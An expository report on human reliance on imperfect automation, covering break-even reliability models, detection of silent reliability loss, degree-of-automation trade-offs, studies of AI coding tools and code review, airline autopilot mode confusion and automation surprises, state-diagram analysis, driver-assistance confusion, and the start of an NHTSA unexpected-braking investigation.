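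Rein and colleagues wanted a threshold for judging the Conflict Probe, a real tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above 65% if they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no warning, and below 65% if they counted none of them. Nobody had settled which of these pairs should count, so they could not use the threshold to tell whether the tool was good enough.

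In other experiments, the crossover is elsewhere or hard to locate. Xu, Ma and colleagues estimated it at about 55% for people identifying types of vehicle, in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*. A 90% reliable aid significantly shortened the task, while a 50% reliable one hindered people slightly, but not significantly. Overall accuracy did not improve.

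*Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, a study from the Technical University of Berlin, compared manual monitoring with four alarm systems that tended to miss problems and were about 69% to 94% reliable. All four improved monitoring, but the least reliable one demanded more attention, and people did relatively worse at another task they were doing at the same time. Whether that system helped overall depends on how much the other task matters.

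Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below the crossover, even when they would do better to ignore it. One possible reason is that the aid frees attention for other work. Participants in Schuler's experiments accepted somewhat less accurate threat detection so that they could attend more to steering. That tradeoff can be sensible, but an experimenter who measures only detection will miss any benefit to steering.

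### A break-even point for a single task

A simple time model shows why no single threshold can hold. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes without the aid. With the aid, a person spends *c* minutes checking the result and, if it is wrong, another *R* minutes repairing it. If *r* is the aid's reliability, the average time with the aid is

*c* + (1 − *r*) × *R*

The aid saves time when this is less than *T*, which means when

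*r* > 1 − (*T* − *c*) / *R*

For a task with *T* = 10, *c* = 4 and *R* = 15 minutes, the break-even reliability is 1 − 6/15, or 60%. If checking takes eight minutes instead of four, the break-even rises to 1 − 2/15, or about 87%. An aid with 70% reliability would save a minute and a half per task in the first case and add two and a half minutes in the second.

The table gives the break-even reliability for other values, all for a task that takes ten minutes by hand.

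| Time to check | Repair takes 10 minutes | Repair takes 15 minutes | Repair takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 20% | 47% | 73% |
| 4 minutes | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 87% | 93% |

When repair means throwing the result away and doing the task by hand, *R* equals *T*, and a quick check makes even a poor aid worthwhile. A translator who can see at a glance that a machine's sentence is useless loses little time. But repair can take longer than the original task if the person first has to find the fault or undo its effects. If checking takes as long as the task, the aid cannot save time even if it is always right.

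The model so far assumes that the check catches every error. Suppose instead that it catches a share *s* of them, and that each one it misses costs *L* minutes later on. The break-even then becomes

*r* > 1 − (*T* − *c*) / (*s* × *R* + (1 − *s*) × *L*)

If the check in the first example catches 90% of errors and each missed error wastes 150 minutes, the average time lost to a wrong result rises from 15 minutes to 28.5, and the break-even rises from 60% to 79%. This comparison somewhat understates the aid's value, because people working by hand also make mistakes. If they let through an error of the same kind in 2% of tasks, manual work takes an average of 13 minutes per task, including the time lost to those errors, and the break-even falls to 68%.

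With the same numbers, skipping the check saves time once reliability exceeds about 97%. Without a check, each task takes (1 − *r*) × 150 minutes on average. At 98%, that is three minutes, compared with about four and a half for checked work. A person who stops checking a very reliable aid may therefore be making good use of time, but only as long as the reliability lasts. If it falls to 90%, unchecked work takes 15 minutes per task, which is longer than doing everything by hand.

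The model treats a minute of checking as equal to a minute of the original work, although checking may be more tedious or need a more senior person. It also leaves out any skill people lose by no longer doing the task themselves.

### Losing reliability unnoticed

An automated aid can become less reliable without any sign, for instance when a camera lens slowly gets dirty or a factory changes its product. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far reliability must fall before people notice. They reanalysed their earlier experiment, in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches.

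Participants first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 practice trials. It was right 75% or 90% of the time. They then inspected 100 more screens, during which its reliability stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points. They checked the aid's individual results and pressed a "Failure" button once they judged it had become less reliable.

From these reports, Tan and colleagues estimated the loss at which half of participants would have pressed the button.

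| Screens inspected | Loss needed, starting at 75% | Loss needed, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 screens are extrapolations, because no participant experienced a loss of more than ten points. For the first 60 screens, the differences between the two columns could easily be due to chance. After that, people needed a clearly larger loss when the aid had started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to dismiss early errors as bad luck.

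The low figure of 2.5 points partly reflects false reports. An aid that falls from 75% to 72.5% makes on average 27.5 errors in 100 screens instead of 25, a difference too small to detect by counting. Under the fitted model, a typical participant using the 75% aid had about a 31% chance of reporting a failure by the hundredth screen when nothing had changed, compared with about 9% for the 90% aid. People were therefore more willing to report a failure in the less reliable aid, so the low figure doesn't show that they were better at detecting its decline.

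A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors. According to the model, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of reporting the decline within 20 screens and 53% within 40. Someone who uses an aid five times a day would take eight working days to reach 40 uses. Detection is probably slower in ordinary work, because the participants knew that a decline was possible, had just learned the starting level and were checking the results. Schuler found that people check less as an aid becomes more accurate, which makes the problem worse because they then see fewer of the errors that would reveal a decline.

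### More automation and harder recovery

The repair time *R* also depends on how much of the work the automation does, which researchers call the degree of automation. A hospital system might only draw attention to abnormal symptoms, or it might also suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. At higher degrees of automation, people have less to do, but they may also know less about what is going on when they suddenly have to take over.

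In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies of this trade-off. Higher degrees of automation went with better performance and lower workload when the automation worked, but with worse performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what the system is currently doing, also declined.

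The evidence that more automation helps in routine work was stronger than the evidence that it hurts after a failure. The rank correlation between degree of automation and performance averaged +0.51 in routine work (16 studies) and −0.34 after a failure (nine studies). Results for workload and situation awareness varied widely across studies. The harm appeared greatest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them.

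In the time model, more automation makes tasks faster when all goes well but failures slower to repair, so the break-even reliability can rise or fall. If automating another step cuts two minutes from every task but doubles a 15-minute repair, it saves time overall only if the automation fails in fewer than about 13% of tasks.

Most participants in these studies were students doing simplified tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such data could guide the design of complex workplaces. They then looked for the trade-off in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, where licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation,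 and that they observed neither the expected change in workload nor worse performance after failures.

Wickens and Onnasch replied, among other objections, that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. The automation in the experiment guided crews through test procedures for a pressure-relief system. The crews faced a valve that did not close, but the guidance kept working. An aid that helps people deal with faults in the plant might well improve their response to such a fault, however much of the work it does.

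The measure of situation awareness was also questionable. It tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment, but not whether they knew the current values. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings agreed with the lumberjack effect.

The first objection is the most serious because it means the two sides measured responses to different kinds of failure. The plant experiment provides some evidence that extensive automation need not leave experienced crews less able to deal with a broken valve, but little evidence about how they would cope with wrong instructions from the automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, and they regard the question as open.

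### Checking code written by AI

AI coding tools are a good test of the time model because programmers can write the same code themselves. Here *T* is the time to write a change by hand, *c* is the time to read and test the tool's output, and *R* is the time to correct it. Errors missed by these checks can surface months later. None of the studies below measured all of these separately, but together they show how programmers spend their time.

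A randomised trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

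Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This suggests another reason people keep using an aid below its break-even point: they cannot tell that it is below that point. A developer does each task only once, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way.

The result applies to tools that are now old, to large, mature projects and to people who knew those projects very well. These people have a small *T*, so a tool can save them less time. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools (METR, 2026). By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out a whole task instead of suggesting a few lines.

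For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though the pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time, and METR thinks the true benefit is probably greater than it measured.

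Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. The time model depends on how long the person is occupied, which some participants found difficult to record. The second trial is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up, but it is enough to suggest that the 19% slowdown does not describe later tools well.

Trials of individual tasks also leave out review by colleagues. In most companies, a developer submits a change as a pull request, and another developer reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers used Cursor and then mainly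 Claude Code, and the models Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out during the study.

The company came close to its goal after ten months. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes in the output of coworkers whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with experience. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. But the developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also placed no limits on use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

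The extra work fell on the reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did.

So far the company has little sign of damage. The rate at which developers had to undo merged changes stayed flat, and so did later fixes. Much of the human review may have been catching few serious errors, or AI review may have caught them equally well. The harm may also take longer to appear. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects that adopted Cursor sped up in the short term but also accumulated technical debt, meaning code that works now but makes later changes harder. Nobody has to undo such code, so the company's figures would not show it. And with twice as many changes, a flat rate still means about twice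 as many to undo.

AI code review does not clearly ease the burden on the people who remain responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined a wider survey with interviews of 24 developers who had heavy review loads. Developers said that AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. This may be because the teams under the most pressure were the most likely to adopt it, which a survey cannot rule out.

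The gains shrink further between writing code and releasing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Across three generations of tools, commits (saved sets of changes) rose cumulatively by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases rose by much less. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total app use did not.

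Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human steps that remain, such as deciding what to build and whether it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Roughly, if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would use only about 2.5% more of it for each unit of human effort. Cheaper code therefore adds little to output when people's time for the other steps is scarce. But some of the extra commits may have been experiments that nobody meant to release, which would widen the gap even without a bottleneck.

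| Study | Tools | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex, from August 2025 | Tasks took 18% or 4% less time, neither clearly different from zero |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, up to the period of Opus 4.6 | Output nearly doubled, and so did the load per reviewer |
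| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents | Commits rose by up to 180%, releases by much less |

Factors other than the models also contribute to the differences between these results. He and colleagues found large gains in newer codebases and hardly any in old ones, which may partly explain why the developers in METR's first trial, who worked on mature projects, did so badly. They could not separate the effects of the three model generations, because developers were gaining experience at the same time. None of the studies covers models released after May 2026.

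A better model makes fewer errors, which reduces the time spent on repairs, but it does not by itself make code faster to read. Checking therefore takes up a growing share of the remaining time unless people check less or leave it to software. The software company StrongDM has gone furthest in this direction, instructing its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In the ten-minute example, using the aid without any checks is worthwhile only if it is right more than about 93% of the time, assuming a missed error leads to 150 minutes of lost time. Automated tests that quickly catch half of the errors would lower that threshold to about 87%. If a missed error leads to ten times as much lost time, the aid has to be right about 99% of the time even with those tests.

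## When operators cannot tell what the automation is doing

A programmer who doubts an AI tool's code can at least read it, but a pilot who wants to check an autopilot has to work out what it will do next, mostly from a few abbreviations on a display. If the aircraft does something the pilot did not expect, researchers call this an automation surprise.

Many surprises involve modes. A mode determines what the automation controls and its target values, so the same action can have different effects in different modes. In a simple case of mode confusion, someone presses the right keys for a password but enters it incorrectly because they haven't noticed that caps lock is on.

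Surprise can be gradual. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise from startle, a bodily reaction to something intense or threatening. A pilot who slowly realises the aircraft should have started its descent a minute ago is surprised but may not be startled.

### How a surprise develops

Pilots of a modern airliner can instruct the autopilot in two ways. They can type a whole route, with altitudes and speeds, into the flight management computer, or they can dial a single target, such as a new altitude, on a control panel and press a button to select a mode. Codes of two to four letters at the top of the main flight display show which modes are active.

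The mode can also change without a button press. An autopilot climbing to a selected altitude changes mode as it levels off. It may also change mode to keep the aircraft from flying too fast or too slowly.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe what happens when a crew misses or misunderstands a change in what the automation is set to do. At first, nothing looks wrong, and the crew seldom discovers the error from the displays. They usually notice it only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have descended, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to correct it. Woods and Sarter found the potential for surprises greatest when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about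 what it is doing and will do next.

These breakdowns can occur even when the equipment has no fault. Woods and Sarter report that designers often responded to evidence of them by saying that the system had "performed as designed". That can be true, and an engineer who tests the equipment afterwards may find nothing to repair.

### A climb and a missed descent

The Boeing 737-300 has a vertical speed mode, in which the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold a rate of climb while the engines adjust to hold the airspeed. If the pilot selects too high a rate, the engines eventually reach their limit and the aircraft slows down. The autopilot then changes to level change mode, in which the nose position controls the airspeed and the rate of climb is whatever the engines can sustain. The table shows such a climb, with invented speeds and rates.

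| Stage | Active mode | What the nose position controls | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb begins | Vertical speed | Rate of climb | 3,000 feet a minute at 280 knots |
| Engines reach their limit | Vertical speed | Rate of climb | 3,000 feet a minute, airspeed falling |
| Airspeed leaves the permitted range | Level change | Airspeed | Nose drops, climb slows to 1,500 feet a minute, mode code changes |

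The change protects the aircraft from losing too much speed. But the climb rate has halved without any action by the pilot. If the crew had to reach a certain altitude by a certain point, they may now fail to.

Pilots described this change repeatedly in a survey that Sarter and Woods (1993) reported in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They also described a case in which the aircraft did not start its descent. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the planned cruise altitude in the flight management computer. The autopilot, the automatic throttles and the vertical navigation mode, which follows the altitudes and speeds in the computer, were engaged.

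When the aircraft reached the displayed descent point, it stayed level. Its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out the reason and started the descent themselves. The computer then descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path. The steep descent triggered an alert at air traffic control, and the airspeed rose to the aircraft's maximum. The pilots' original omission was tiny and had no visible effect until the descent was due.

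A wrong forecast can cause a similar surprise even when the crew has omitted nothing. During a descent on a calculated path, an unexpected tailwind can make the aircraft accelerate. Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, describe how vertical navigation can then switch abruptly from following the path to controlling the speed. The aircraft leaves the path even though the pilots programmed it correctly.

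### What pilots knew about their autopilots

Sarter and Woods sent their survey to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed there were modes and features they did not understand. Vertical navigation prompted the most reports of specific problems, with 63. In 25 of these, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated and so could not always anticipate what the aircraft would do.

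Pilots with problems to report may be over-represented because the response rate was low. Sarter and Woods therefore also observed ten crews training for the same aircraft. The crews soon learned the routine procedures, but in their last sessions many still had trouble with unusual situations. For example, they could recite how the system behaved in a normal take-off and then fail to apply this to an aborted one.

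The third study was an experiment in which twenty airline pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training for it. The instructor, who played the second pilot and air traffic control, gave them tasks based on the problems found earlier and asked what they expected the aircraft to do.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The less common tasks went much worse.

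| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the automatic throttles |
| Predict the two main mode codes during take-off | 5 named both |
| Say at what altitude the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew |
| Leave the approach mode once it is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Start an automatic approach | 8 did not first select a lower altitude, so the aircraft did not descend |
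| Engage a mode after entering new targets | 7 forgot at least once |

The take-off result is the most worrying. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the levers forward to take-off thrust. If a pilot who is trying to stop pulls the levers back without disconnecting the system, they move forward again. Some pilots said later that they would have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not know that the levers will move has no reason to hold them.

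During the final descent, the experimenters cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The relevant indicators disappeared from the instrument the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods did not time the delay precisely, but the result suggests that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a failure.

The experiment was small, and the pilots were volunteers. Several tasks tested what they could say when asked, which may differ from what they would do. But the pilots had time to think, and nothing dangerous was happening, so real emergencies could easily produce worse results. The questions also revealed gaps in knowledge that some pilots had not known they had, and a survey cannot detect such gaps.

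The same researchers later ran a full simulation of airline flights on the Airbus A320, whose automation was more autonomous. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more cases where pilots stepped in late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. A more independent system may need fewer instructions, but it also gives the crew fewer reasons to check what it is doing.

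### How often it happens and how much it matters

Simulator studies provoke surprises on purpose, so they cannot show how common surprises are in service. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about normal flights and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in 110 flights.

De Boer and Dekker (2017) report in *Models of Automation Surprise* that about 90% of the surprises in the same survey did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. Only one of the 180 reported surprises resulted in damage to the aircraft. They estimate that about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

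At these rates, an airline with 2,000 pilots would have about 6,000 surprises a year, and about 600 of them would put the aircraft in an undesired state. The true numbers would be somewhat lower, because two pilots on the same flight may both count the same event.

Albano and colleagues ran a similar survey of 145 Brazilian airline pilots, but asked specifically about mode confusion. The pilots reported an average of two cases a year, and less experienced pilots were more likely to report it. Vertical navigation modes caused the most confusion, and confusion was most common in the last stages of flight. *Automation Surprise*, a news summary from Avi-Go, credits Joris Field with a survey that has the same number of pilots and the same average, but this seems to be the Brazilian survey.

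Both surveys depend on memory and leave out confusion that nobody noticed. A pilot can be wrong about the active mode for several minutes and never find out if the aircraft behaves as it would have in the mode the pilot assumed. Pilots may therefore be wrong about what the automation is doing far more often than the three times a year that it surprises them.

Incident reports contain more of the serious cases. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the 2012 reports by airline crews to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System and found 234 automation surprises. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Only ten reports described an unexpected mode change that the crew caught before it affected the flight. These findings agree with Woods and Sarter's observation that pilots learn of the problem from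 the aircraft's behaviour.

More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when pilots are busy and often have to change their plans. Trippe and Mauro identified a likely trigger in 213 cases, and in 140 of these it was an inappropriate action by the pilots. But in 73 of the 140, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in about 28 others they were dealing with an equipment problem. The missed descent above would fit the first group, because the crew changed altitude as instructed but overlooked the other changes this required.

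The incident reports and the Dutch survey differ on who notices a surprise. In the survey, 89% of pilots said they noticed it themselves, and none credited air traffic control. In the incident reports, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20% of all cases, and in 69% of those where the aircraft went off course. The survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours surprises they noticed themselves. Crews may also be more likely to file a report when a controller has seen the mistake.

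Few of these events end in an accident, but the exceptions are severe. Avi-Go describes a Thai Airways Boeing 777 that descended too low on its approach to Melbourne in 2011. Controllers told the crew to abandon the approach, and the pilots took about a minute to begin climbing. Investigators concluded that a change in the aircraft's pitch had probably surprised the captain. In 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines 777 wrongly expected the automatic throttles to maintain a safe speed, and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco.

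Woods and Sarter attribute the small number of accidents to pilots' skill in working around the automation's defects. They add that an accident also requires several other things to go wrong at the same time, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or an unfamiliar situation. A low accident rate is therefore weak evidence of good design, because skilled pilots would also keep the rate low if the design were poor.

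### Poor feedback, poor training or too much complexity

Woods and Sarter mostly blame how designers fit automation and people together. They reject both the explanation that pilots are careless and the complaint that cockpits have too much automation. The pilots who stared at an instrument without noticing that its indicators had disappeared are good evidence for their view, since more knowledge would not have made a missing symbol easier to see.

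The mode display has a similar weakness. Albano and colleagues cite research by Mumaw and others in which crews spent less than 5% of their viewing time on it. They also cite Polson and Javaux's explanation that crews learn to confirm a mode change from other evidence, such as the movement of the throttles and the response of the aircraft. Those signs are usually reliable and fail mainly when two modes look the same for a while, as in the missed descent.

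Airlines have long relied on training. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a committee of the US airlines' trade association had called about ten years earlier for carriers or their pilots to act promptly to prevent common mode errors. But training time is expensive, and managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers' systems took more time to learn than airlines had available, so pilots learned some basic modes in training and the rest in service.

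Experience seems to help, at least by pilots' own account. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 54% of pilots new to computerised cockpits said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 11% of the 19 pilots who had flown another such aircraft. In the experiment, none of the six trainees could say what happens when the selected climb rate is too high, but nine of the 14 experienced pilots could.

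A later test found no such advantage. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain surprises in which the automation had worked properly. Each pilot received three of five events, and the researchers analysed 178 of the questionnaires.

| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
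| Aircraft climbs on after the pilot selects a new altitude during level-off | 49% |
| Aircraft does not turn immediately after take-off | 48% |
| Aircraft ignores a change of runway | 29% |
| Aircraft misses altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

Pilots' performance depended on the event, and neither flying hours nor time on automated aircraft predicted who would do well. Most pilots could explain the overshoot, because a person flying by hand might overshoot in the same way. The last two events depended on the flight management computer's internal calculations, which pilots cannot see. Some wrong answers may also have come from unfamiliar equipment, because the events did not always apply to the aircraft the pilot was flying.

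Mauro and colleagues conclude that the automation has to be complex because flying is complex, and that pilots need to learn more than procedures. Pilots should know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches that target or fails to. But the results can equally support better displays, because pilots did worst where the relevant information was hidden. Showing them that information might help as much as teaching them to infer it.

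Another explanation is complacency. In a model by Parasuraman and Manzey, people who trust automation too much stop checking it. In a model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, people fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large. De Boer and Dekker compared the two models and judged that the Dutch survey favoured the second. For example, 59% of pilots said their last surprise had not reduced their trust in the automation, whereas under the complacency model even one contradictory experience can reduce it considerably.

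De Boer and Dekker's evidence on causes is less convincing. They report that overtrust or complacency made up only 12% of the causes pilots named, and that pilots mentioned lack of knowledge in 19% of surprises. These percentages seem to have different bases. Pilots named overtrust in 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21%, so it was about as common as lack of knowledge. They most often named a system malfunction, in 63% of surprises. Because aircraft systems are so reliable, De Boer and Dekker interpret these answers as a lack of understanding. But some of the malfunctions may have been real, since Trippe and Mauro traced 24% of their cases to the automation or another technical system.

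None of these studies varied the display and the training separately, so they cannot show how much each contributes. The disagreement is also narrower than it appears. Sarter and Woods recommended both continuing training and clearer indications. Trippe and Mauro did too, and also wanted changes to the air traffic procedures that force late reprogramming. Deciding which to rely on when time is short is harder. Pilots in the simulator did not always recall what they could recite in a classroom, which is a reason to prefer automation that requires them to know less.

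### Finding the traps with state diagrams

Designers can look for possible surprises before an aircraft flies. They draw a state diagram of the machine, which shows its states and the events that move it from one to another, and a second diagram of how the user believes the machine works. They then run the two together and look for combinations of states that don't match. The computer scientist John Rushby developed a version of this method around 2000, as did Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann.

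One example is a simplified autopilot that climbs to a selected altitude. The pilot can turn a wheel to change the rate of climb.

| Machine state | Aircraft comes close to the selected altitude | Pilot turns the wheel | Aircraft reaches the selected altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, level-off armed | Changes to capturing | Climbs at the new rate | – |
| Capturing (easing into level flight) | – | Changes to climbing, level-off cancelled | Changes to level |
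| Climbing, level-off cancelled | – | Climbs at the new rate | Keeps climbing |

The example ends with the fourth state, level. The pilot's diagram has only two states, "climbing and will level off" and "level". The pilot believes that the wheel changes only the rate of climb and that the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude.

The two diagrams agree at first. If the pilot turns the wheel early in the climb, the machine stays armed and the pilot still expects it to level off. When the aircraft nears the selected altitude, the machine switches to capturing. The pilot's diagram has no capturing state, so it does not change, but this does no harm if nothing else happens, because both diagrams still end at "level".

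If the pilot turns the wheel during the capture, the machine cancels the level-off, but the pilot still believes that the aircraft will level off. Of the eight possible combinations of machine state and pilot belief, four are reachable from the start in the two diagrams, and this is the only one of those four in which the belief doesn't match the machine's state. The pilot discovers the mismatch when the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude.

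| Machine state | Pilot's belief | Do they agree on whether the aircraft will level off? |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing, level-off armed | Will level off | Yes |
| Capturing | Will level off | Yes |
| Level | Level | Yes |
| Climbing, level-off cancelled | Will level off | No |

Changing either diagram can remove the disagreement. The designer can change the machine once so that the wheel leaves the level-off armed, which makes the pilot's simple picture correct. This is a drawback if pilots sometimes use the wheel to cancel a level-off on purpose. The airline can instead teach pilots about the capture state. Their diagram then needs two more states, and they must also notice when the capture begins, which depends on the display. This solution relies on every pilot remembering the rule and seeing the signal on every flight.

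The method can also reveal actions that exist only in the user's diagram. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, six of the 20 pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the approach mode off, so their diagrams contained an arrow that was missing from the machine's diagram. Combining the two diagrams would show the pilot believing that the mode was off while it continued to steer the aircraft.

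A person can check eight combinations of modes by hand, but ten subsystems with four modes each can combine in just over a million ways. A program called a model checker can search them all. Rushby used one to reproduce a real surprise in which an MD-88 airliner climbed through its assigned altitude after the pilot had unintentionally cancelled the capture.

The result depends on how accurately the diagram represents the user's beliefs. Designers can base it on manuals, training material or interviews, but pilots' beliefs differ, as the explanations collected by Mauro and colleagues show. A search that finds no disagreement for one plausible pilot may therefore miss one that could mislead another.

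A model checker also shows only that a disagreement is possible. If the capture lasts 15 seconds of a ten-minute climb, a turn of the wheel at a random moment would fall within the capture 2.5% of the time. The real chance could be much higher, because pilots have good reason to adjust the climb near its end.

### Mode confusion on the road

A car with partial driving automation has far fewer modes than an airliner. If the driver can use speed control with or without steering assistance, the main combinations are both functions on, speed control alone, and neither. But all the conditions that Woods and Sarter identified can still be present. The steering assistance may switch off by itself when the lane markings fade, the only signal may be a small symbol changing colour, and the driver may not know that speed control can stay on without steering assistance.

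Speed control alone is the most deceptive of the three combinations. The car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, as it did with both functions on, and on a straight road it may stay in its lane for several seconds. The driver gets clear evidence of the change only when the car fails to follow a bend.

A driver who misunderstands what the automation is doing has much less time to correct the error than a pilot. If a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) goes straight on at a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it will be about 0.9 metres off its path after one second, enough to put a wheel on the lane line. An aircraft climbing through its selected altitude at 2,000 feet a minute takes nine seconds to overshoot by 300 feet, and there is usually nothing nearby for it to hit.

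In a diary study published in 2017, Endsley, the human-factors researcher who had questioned Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, recorded her experience with the automation in a Tesla Model S over six months of driving. She encountered mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. One informed driver with one car cannot show how often this happens to others, and the car's software has changed a great deal since. But as an expert on situation awareness who was looking for such problems, she should have been harder to confuse than most drivers.

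The pilot surveys do not show how often drivers are confused by their cars' automation. Airline pilots train on their aircraft for weeks, fly with a second pilot and are monitored by a controller, whereas a driver may never have read the manual. Drivers could therefore be confused more often than pilots, and other people may not notice when they are. Road testers have counted how often steering assistance switches off without a clear warning, but this measures opportunities for confusion, not how many drivers were confused.

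## Braking and other actions without cause

Everyone in a car notices when it brakes on an empty road, whereas a driver may not notice for some time that steering assistance has switched off. Unneeded braking is a false alarm from a system that acts instead of warning, and its designer faces the same choice of threshold as with an alert. A driver can ignore a false warning, but false braking slows the car before the driver can judge whether anything is there.

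The harm from unneeded braking varies widely. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, counted 25,900 reports of it in Teslas, none of which involved a crash, and 347 reports about Daimler trucks, 24 of which involved a crash.

### The Tesla investigation

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 into the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. Its opening file, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints from the previous nine months. Drivers described rapid braking at highway speed, without warning and often several times on one drive.

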